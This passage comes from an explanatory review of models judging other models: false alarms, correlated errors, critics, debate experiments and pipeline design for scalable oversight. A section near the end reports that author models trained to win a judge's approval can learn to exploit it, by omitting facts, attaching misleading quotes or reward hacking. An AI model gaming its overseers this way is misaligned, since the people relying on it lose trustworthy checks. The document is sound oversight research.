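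Kumar and colleagues also varied how much of the source the judge saw when checking 166 answers based on retrieved documents. With the full source, the judge found 92.7% of the errors and raised 3.36 false alarms per error-free answer. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, and false alarms rose to 3.73 per error-free answer.

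Asking for citations worked better. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for every problem it flagged, false alarms fell to 2.88, while recall fell by only half a percentage point.

Having the judge restate the source before its verdict did not help, and on summaries of long documents it lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. A judge that restated its grading instructions instead was even less accurate, so the extra writing itself may have caused some of the drop. Evidence extraction may carry the same risk, although copying out one value is a different task from restating a whole document.

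The measurements on these retrieved-document answers depend on how the judge's complaints are matched to the marked errors. The researchers mostly used a small language model to do the matching. By its matches, the judge found 65% of the errors in a larger set of such answers without the source and 91% with it. A stricter method based on quoted text gave 95% and 92%, so the gain in recall disappeared. The results on the 1,100 labelled claims required no matching.

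Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the thresholds the researchers had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The test with 11% of the source fell short because of its false alarms. Most of the quantitative predictions from the theory behind the study failed, so the measured effects deserve more trust than the theory. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the researchers wrote them.

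### When a model acts on the judge's complaints

False alarms can do more damage when an author model revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own outputs after a report from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored the results without a language-model judge. The table shows the percentage that was correct. For instruction following, this is the percentage of requirements, such as a length limit, that were met.

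| Feedback | Instruction following | Quiz answers | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the necessary evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the necessary evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Report from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction-following test, the judge without the evidence did not see the instructions. Revisions based on its reports fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the original answers had met. A model told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 requirements, and the rest broke because of other edits. On a subset of 300 answers, the score fell with each round of revision, from 85.1% to 68.3% after three.

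Feedback from a judge that was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements still lowered the score by 8 points. This setup is closer to a real system in which a judge is given a user's question but not the developer's hidden instructions.

Only the quiz questions test factual claims here. Feedback from the judge that saw each question and answer but not the source text lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. That is not clearly worse than the 3.0-point loss when the author model was only told to revise.

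In this test, a better judge helped only when it had the source text as evidence. With the text, feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised quiz accuracy by 15.7 points, while Gemini's raised it by 1.3. Without the text, Haiku's feedback lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

### Does repeating the same check help?

Running a judge several times and taking a vote helps most when its mistakes vary from run to run. Zhang and Martinez tested this by collecting ten verdicts on each answer from each of their seven models. They measured ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, separately for correct and incorrect answers. If there are N verdicts, they contain as much information as this many independent ones:

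N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On a test set in which half the answers were correct, the correlation between a judge's repeated runs (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More runs would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ. For the least correlated judge under the standard prompt, this limit is about two.

The researchers also simulated a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A single run was right about 86% of the time, and a majority vote of ten independent runs was right 99.6% of the time. When the runs were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the vote was right about 88% of the time, and at ρ = 0.9 it was no better than a single run. The earlier example of a judge that votes four times assumed independent runs, so it overstates how much voting would change a real judge's errors.

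Consistent verdicts can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. A common statistical method for estimating error rates from repeated verdicts assumes that the runs are independent, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. All seven models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the correlations between runs may be different for frontier models.

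### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Using several models seems more promising than running one model repeatedly, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without an explanation. The judges graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, so this was not a fact-checking test.

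The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels, such as a score from 1 to 5. When the three language models judged the same items, 86.5% of their verdicts repeated the wrong answer given by Decider, a model from Perplexity, compared with 47.9% expected if the models' mistakes were independent. For Jev, the other decision model, the figure was 96.0%, compared with 50.3% expected. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated most of these errors.

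Combining the judges therefore brought little benefit. No panel that took the middle verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member. The researchers also tried sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model. This often saved money, but with the cheaper language models it improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off using the test data.

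Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the labels. Several people had rated 72 of the confident Jev errors, and they had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Judges might share fewer errors on factual claims with a clear answer. In the cardiology study described earlier, disagreement between two judges was a useful sign that an accepted claim was wrong.

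Models differ in which kinds of error they detect. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven older models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. On 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.3%, but it chose correctly in only 36.7% of the pairs where the error was a missing qualification. Llama-3.3-70B scored 68.3% overall and 56.7% on those pairs. There were only 30 such pairs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would detect missing qualifications.

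The way answers are presented also affects some models much more than others. On a different set of difficult answer pairs, Li and colleagues counted a judge as correct only if it chose the sound answer in both the plain version and an altered one. Llama scored 73.9% when the altered version had a more polished style, but 32.2% when padding made the faulty answer about twice as long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both. A second judge that is less sensitive to length or style could therefore correct mistakes they cause.

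### Do different framings of one model make different mistakes?

Combining two framings of the same model would be easier than finding a second good judge, but how much it helps depends on whether both framings miss the same errors. These studies provide only partial evidence on this. Zhang and Martinez used three prompts on the same answers, but they report correlations only between repeated verdicts under a single prompt.

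Rao and Callison-Burch had the language models judge one criterion at a time and then all the criteria together. On Jev's confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts with the first method and 96.8% with the second. If both percentages cover the same items, at least about 93% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer under both framings. For Decider's errors, the minimum is about 75%. These items were chosen because another judge was confidently wrong about them, so the overlap on ordinary errors could be much smaller.

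The peer-review benchmark includes a comparison closer to what a developer would need. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much six review systems overlapped in the astrophysics errors they found. Two of the systems were Claude Code running on the same model, one with the one-sentence prompt and the other with the detailed instructions. The correlations for all pairs, including this one, were between 0.2 and 0.54, where 0 would mean that two systems found the same errors no more often than chance.

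That range implies a modest benefit from combining the two framings. With the detailed instructions alone, Claude Code missed 39% of the errors. If the two sets of misses were independent, the two reviews together would miss only 28%. With a correlation in the reported range, they would miss between 32% and 39%. The review with the short prompt was weak and ran no checks, so combining two more capable framings might help more. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would increase if the pipeline kept every objection from both reviews.

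## What have experiments with AI critics and debate shown about these errors?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers used labels to identify the judge's mistakes. Scalable oversight is meant for work without such labels, where the author model may know more than its supervisor and the supervisor may have time to read only part of the work. The supervisor usually can't tell whether a particular verdict is wrong, so it has to learn in advance, from tests on similar work with known answers, how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

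If a developer trains the author model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's mistakes can also spread to that model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds a reward from a good answer. A judge that regularly accepts one kind of false claim may therefore train the author model to make more claims of that kind.

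Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker supervisor, and each changes the task. A critic lists the flaws in an answer, so the supervisor only has to check the list. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge compares their cases. Factored cognition splits a question into smaller ones that different people or models answer separately.

### Critics and the bugs they invent

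In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained a language model on critiques written by people. Reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers considered 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid with the critiques and 73% without them, so precision hardly changed. But the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

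Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly narrow. A critic's failure to identify a flaw is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound, since the same model might reject the answer if asked for a verdict.

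Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and wrote an explanation of each one. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

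CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false one.

The researchers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. A search program produced 28 critiques of each answer and chose among them using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for commenting on more passages. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques but also more invented problems, much like a lower threshold. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because they would have needed a separate training run to test each setting.

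Training also improved discrimination. On bugs that contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT code, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

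### When a critic helps an AI judge

In these OpenAI experiments, the critics assisted people. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic also helps a weaker AI judge, using programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model answered each problem, and a second copy of it acted as the critic, saying whether it agreed and why. After both copies had argued, the judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge was also given only the first copy's defense of its answer.

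In three of the five pairs of models, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while false alarms stayed about the same, so the judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped in the pairs where it was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. In one of the other pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

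The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they also took on its mistakes. With only five pairs, the researchers couldn't rule out that the more capable models simply did better. The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. For one pair, a simpler prompt raised the judge's F1 without a critic, which cut the gain from adding one from 14.0 points to 7.3.

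Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs where the critic helped, so a pipeline could get nearly the same result with a single critique.

### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. In their version, the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge has to check only a small part of it. For example, one debater might say that the Harwick footbridge cost £2.4 million and quote that figure from the article. The opponent would reply that the figure was the budget. The judge could then settle the question by reading one sentence.

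Later experiments mostly use a looser version in which the judge reads the whole exchange. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a model argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds of up to 150 words each. A program checked whether their quotes appeared in the story, and the judge then chose an answer.

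The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by generating several and keeping the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In debates, the extra skill helped the debater defending the right answer more than it helped the opponent. A consultant defending the wrong answer had no opponent to argue against it.

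These results depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell it was false.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, science and questions about images. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, judges were usually also more accurate with debate than when they answered without help. But they were most accurate when given the article, which fits the earlier finding that evidence can matter more than framing.

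On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly. More rounds of debate made no significant difference either.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use AI. The judge was about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall accuracy can hide this problem when the consultant is usually right, as it was on 88% of the questions with a hidden article.

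When an opponent was present, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones, so they became both stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, their overall accuracy was lower with an opponent. The model choosing the answer was usually right, so the additional right answers they rejected outnumbered the additional wrong ones.

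### Debates about factual claims

The questions about stories are a poor match for fact-checking, because the judge can't know anything about the subject beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, and the judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

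| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but people still chose the false statement about four times in ten after reading a debate. Confidence was also a weaker guide to accuracy than in Khan and colleagues' study. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% for the questions about stories.

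Most of the AI judges started with high scores and had little room to improve, and they knew more than the people did, which makes the two groups hard to compare. But Gemma had plenty of room to improve and did much worse after the debate. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

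An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people more than consultancy did. The benefit was largest, at 15.2%, for people with mainstream beliefs, who probably needed correction least. After a debate, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Most AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study were also more accurate than people after a debate, but the debate was not necessarily the reason, given how accurate those judges were before it.

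### Are more accurate models easier to check?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing even without a debate. In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Seven models answered 200 questions from each of five test sets. Three small AI models then rated each answer as right or wrong, first without the answering model's explanation and then with it.

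The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether the rater had first accepted it, so that raters could not score well by accepting everything. Their score, v_bal, is the average accuracy of the rater's second verdict across the four groups, where chance is 0.5.

The table shows the results for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects. The last two columns are rough estimates of discrimination and threshold, calculated from the published rates with the groups weighted equally.

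| Author model | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught, if first accepted | Wrong answers caught, if first rejected | v_bal | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 48% | 84% | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 33% | 66% | 0.63 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 32% | 84% | 0.65 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 7% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.5 | +1.3 |
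| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% | 0.56 | 0.8 | +1.4 |

The more accurate models were no easier to check, and the raters usually caught far fewer of their mistakes. DeepSeek-V3's explanations were especially convincing. When the raters had correctly rejected one of its wrong answers, they changed their minds 72% of the time after reading the explanation.

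Zhu and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy does not make errors easier to detect. The estimates of d' and c suggest that on MMLU, the raters mostly became more lenient towards the stronger models. Grok-4 was the only model for which they were clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, their discrimination was also lower for DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 and Llama4-Maverick, at about 0.6 compared with 0.8–0.9 for the other models.

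This leniency can cancel out much of the benefit of a better author model. Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers and the four groups carry equal weight as before. OLMo2-7B would give 437 wrong answers, and the raters would accept about 148 of them. DeepSeek-V3 would give 167 wrong answers, and the raters would accept about 140. DeepSeek-V3's accepted answers would still be right more often (85% versus 71%), because the raters would also accept more of its right answers.

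The cause is uncertain. A stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where a small rater would struggle with or without an explanation. Some of its apparent mistakes may also be correct answers that were labelled wrong. The pattern had exceptions, as Llama4-Maverick had the highest v_bal on a set of difficult maths problems and Qwen3 had the highest on TruthfulQA.

A small test with 19 students suggests that explanations don't reliably help people either. The students judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

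### Splitting the question

Factored cognition is meant to avoid relying on one long, persuasive explanation by splitting a question into smaller ones. To check whether the footbridge went over budget, for example, one person or model finds the budget, another finds the final cost, and a third compares the two figures. None of them needs to follow the author model's argument.

A training method called iterated amplification uses the same idea. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as combining the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. Every important subanswer must be right, because whoever combines the answers can't detect a wrong one. Splitting the question badly can cause further mistakes, as can splitting a text badly into claims.

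Zhu and colleagues tested something similar on explanations of factual answers. A small model extracted the claims from each explanation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them one at a time. The small model then rewrote the explanation with a note beside every claim Sonnet had marked wrong or unverifiable. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three author models. Rewriting the explanations in numbered steps or simpler language did not reliably help.

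The improvement may come more from Sonnet's knowledge than from splitting the explanation into claims. The researchers did not test this by also having Sonnet check each explanation as a whole. Sonnet also saw the full explanation while checking each claim, so the checks were less isolated than factored cognition requires. Finally, Sonnet was stronger than the models it checked, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are weaker than the models they check.

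### Can a persuasive model exploit the judge?

An author model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit how the judge checks its work. For instance, it might leave out facts that weaken its case or attach genuine but misleading quotes.

Zhu and colleagues found signs that training a model on preferred answers makes its errors harder to spot. After this training, Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 66% to 82%. But among the wrong answers that raters had first accepted, the share they caught after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

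Supporters of debate reply that an opponent has a reason to expose such tricks. Their central assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues' results support this for debates with verified quotes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe. But that study used subjective questions, and models can believe false claims.

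The assumption may fail when AI judges discuss a debate among themselves. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave them opposing beliefs. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model seemed to be influenced more by the majority than by which answer was right, so using different models as judges may offer some protection.

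Training results are also mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

An opponent can expose a false claim only if it recognises the error and can explain it in a way the judge can check. One obstacle is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. A newer protocol called prover-estimator debate is designed to reduce this risk, but the case for it is mainly theoretical. The opponent may also share the author model's mistake, especially if both are copies of one model. Elasky and colleagues tested a critic that was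 a copy of the author model, and most of the critic's mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers.

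## How should a pipeline in which models check models be built?

No experiment so far has tested a complete pipeline of the kind the results suggest, so any design has to combine measurements with guesses. The table lists the main decisions in the order a developer makes them. "Measured" means that an experiment compared the options directly. "Inferred" means that the evidence comes from a different task, or from a comparison that changed several things at once.

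| Decision | Suggested default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error? | Ask separately whether claims are true, whether the source supports them and whether the answer is complete | Measured on 60 answers: the best framing for finding gaps was the worst for judging correctness |
| What evidence does the judge see? | The source itself, plus a reference answer only if there is just one right answer | Measured on labelled claims and quiz answers |
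| How does the judge look for each kind of error? | Named checks for known errors, a list of critical facts for omissions, extraction with the claim hidden for dates and amounts | Named checks: measured on trading code. Fact lists: measured on clinical notes. Hiding the claim: inferred |
| How do the verdicts combine? | Recheck every flag, and let one confirmed error fail a text if a single error could do harm | Inferred |
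| Which cases go to people? | Cases with low confidence or disagreeing judges, plus a random sample of the rest | Low confidence and disagreement: measured in fact-checking. The whole mixture: inferred |
| Is this better than one strong judge with the same number of calls? | Try the single judge first | Untested |

Besides accuracy, the choice of evidence affects models' scores and ranking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to check AI-written biographies against web search results, then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. Passages from the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

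VeriScore gives a true claim with no retrieved support the same label as a false one. A pipeline should keep "contradicted" and "no evidence found" apart, because a contradicted claim needs a correction, while a claim without evidence may only need another search. Giving models more material can also make them worse at checking, as Alharbi's models found fewer of the planted errors when they received a paper's figures as well as its text.

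### A pipeline with five stages

Each framing misses different errors, so the pipeline below uses four of them to find possible errors and then checks every flag.

| Stage | What the judge does | Errors it catches | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | Reads the text and source, and lists anything wrong | Unexpected errors, and errors in sentences that claim extraction drops | False alarms, especially from a judge that lists too much |
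| Claim check | Gives a verdict on every extracted claim | Errors the open search skipped | False alarms from wrong passages or badly split claims |
| Omission pass | Lists the critical facts in the source, then looks for each one in the text | Missing facts | False alarms about facts the text could leave out |
| Whole-text reading | Checks causes, sequence and references between sentences | Meaning that splitting removed | False alarms about loose but fair wording |
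| Flag check | Judges each flag in a new call, with the relevant evidence | False alarms from the other stages | False acceptances, when it rejects a real error |

In the footbridge summary, the claim check should catch the wrong cost and the omission pass should catch the missing bearing. The whole-text reading is meant to catch errors that are lost when the text is split into claims, such as a false reason. Nobody has measured how well such a separate reading works.

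The first four stages can run at the same time. They shouldn't share their error counts, since a stated number can lead a judge to invent errors or omit real ones. The judge that writes the list of critical facts also shouldn't see the text.

How a developer divides the named checks among prompts may also matter. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) tested prompts for finding bugs in parallel programs. A general prompt was good at detecting that a program had a bug. Prompts for a single kind of bug also found their targets, but they raised many false alarms by misreporting other bugs as that kind. The researchers therefore used the general prompt to pick the likely kinds of bug, then ran only the matching specialist prompts. In the trading-code experiment, by contrast, one prompt that named all the flaws reduced false alarms, perhaps because the judge could assign each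 flaw to the right category.

The closest measurement for the flag check comes from a different task. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), one call to Gemini looked for the first mistake an AI agent made while operating a phone, and another call rechecked each candidate mistake. The recheck raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and left recall essentially unchanged, so it removed only about 30% of the false alarms.

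A different model may review answers better than the model that wrote them. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had models review answers to 100 olympiad maths problems. The model that wrote the answers caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. A mid-tier model from another family rejected only 2% of the correct answers, and revisions based on its reviews raised final accuracy from 52% to 64%. The two reviewers also differed in ability, so the change of family may not explain the whole difference.

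### When is a claim doubtful enough to flag?

A judge can't avoid both kinds of mistake, so the developer has to decide how much each one costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, C_a the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a false acceptance. Flagging the claim is a mistake only if the claim is sound, so it costs (1 − p) × C_a on average. Passing the claim costs p × C_m on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

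p > C_a / (C_a + C_m)

Suppose a false alarm costs £5 of a reviewer's time. If accepting a wrong drug dose would cost £495, the pipeline should flag any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If accepting a wrong publication year would cost only £5, it should flag a year only when the chance of an error is above 50%.

The rule assumes that a correct flag has no cost. If a person has to read every flag, correct ones take time too, and the cut-off becomes the cost of a review divided by C_m. The two cut-offs are almost equal when the cost of a false acceptance is much higher than the cost of a review.

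### A worked example with 100 reports

Suppose a company checks 100 reports with 20 claims each, and 4% of the claims are false. That makes 80 false claims and 1,920 sound ones. All the rates in this example are assumptions.

In the one-stage design, a judge checks each claim in a separate call. It flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the sound ones, and a person spends five minutes on each flag. In the two-stage design, a second judge with the same rates rechecks every flag, and a person sees only the flags it confirms.

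The "independent" column assumes that the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. The "shared" column assumes that the second judge repeats 70% of the first judge's false alarms, about the same share as in *AndroidFlux*, and confirms every real error the first judge caught.

| | One stage | Two stages, independent errors | Two stages, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 72 | 65 | 72 |
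| False claims passed | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| False alarms a person reads | 192 | 19 | 134 |
| Precision | 27% | 77% | 35% |
| Model calls | 2,000 | 2,264 | 2,264 |
| Human hours | 22 | 7 | 17 |

If the judges make mistakes independently, the second stage saves 15 hours of human work but loses seven real errors. If they make the same mistakes, it loses none but saves only about five hours.

If the pipeline flags a claim whenever either judge objects, shared errors reduce the number of false claims the second judge adds to the catch. Two judges that check every claim and make independent mistakes would together miss only about one of the 80 false claims. If they missed the same claims, they would miss eight, as many as one judge alone, and the extra 2,000 calls would add only false alarms.

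The difference is larger for whole reports. If a single flag holds back a report, the one-stage design would hold back 88% of reports with no false claims, compared with 18% for the two-stage design with independent errors.

The example also assumes that every claim reaches the judge. If claim extraction dropped a tenth of the false claims, the one-stage design would catch 65 instead of 72. An open search could recover some of the dropped claims with 100 extra calls, one per report.

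The cost rule shows which flags deserve a person's time. Before any check, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 24. A flag from one of these judges multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, and a pass divides them by 9. With independent errors, the probabilities are:

| Verdicts | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| The first judge passes it | 0.5% |
| The first judge flags it and the second passes it | 4% |
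| The first judge flags it and nobody rechecks it | 27% |
| Both judges flag it | 77% |

If one judge flags a claim and an equally good judge passes it, the claim has a 4% chance of being false, the same as an unchecked claim. If a false acceptance does more than 24 times as much harm as a false alarm, the second stage should send these claims to a person too.

A program that deletes claims automatically needs more certainty. If deleting a sound claim is as harmful as keeping a false one, the program should delete a claim only when it is more than 50% likely to be false. Two flags are enough to meet that threshold when the judges' errors are independent. With the shared errors in the example, a claim with two flags has only a 35% chance of being false, so most of the claims the program deleted would be sound.

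### Confidence scores

The cost rule requires a probability, but many judges return only a verdict. A developer can ask the judge how confident it is, or look at the probability it gave to the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict. Either number may differ from the chance that the claim is false, which also depends on how common errors are.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that word probabilities were almost useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones when judges returned their verdicts in a fixed data format. On two of the paper's public test sets, at least 99.4% of GPT-4.1 mini's probabilities were above 0.999. The probabilities' AUROC scores on three test sets were 0.37–0.52, about chance or worse.

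VERDI, the proposed alternative, checks the judge's written reasoning for signs of error. It measures how many steps agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and how much of the quoted text appears in the source. A simple statistical model, trained on verdicts known to be right or wrong, combines these signals with features such as length. VERDI scored 0.72–0.91 on the same test sets and needed no extra calls to the judge.

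The company behind the study, Indeed, also used VERDI on AI-written text about jobs and applicants. For three kinds of check with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, sending 17–23% of the verdicts to people would have caught 71–88% of the judge's mistakes. The researchers used the cut-offs that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so the results may be worse on new data.

VERDI can't detect a mistake that the judge argues for consistently. In 59% of the judge's errors on one of the public tests, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. VERDI's main signal may also work poorly for verdicts on whole texts. If a judge correctly fails a text because one of its 20 claims is false, the judge's findings on the other 19 appear to contradict the verdict.

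### Sending doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI judge searched the web and checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

The judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the judge's search results and the passages it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

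Repeated verdicts from one model are often too similar for voting to correct many mistakes, but their agreement was still a useful measure of confidence. Going by the published figures, though, about 125 of the judge's roughly 236 mistakes, more than half, were among the sentences it kept and would never have reached a person. A pipeline should also send people a random sample of confident verdicts, or nobody will learn how often those are wrong.

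What people see about the judge's work affects how well they check it. On the low-confidence sentences, Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of presenting it:

- With only search results and selected passages, raters were right more often when the judge was right (79.3%, up from 71.3%), and did no worse when it was wrong.
- With the judge's reasoning and verdicts as well, they were right 84–86% of the time when the judge was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.
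- With arguments for both verdicts, they did about as well as without help.

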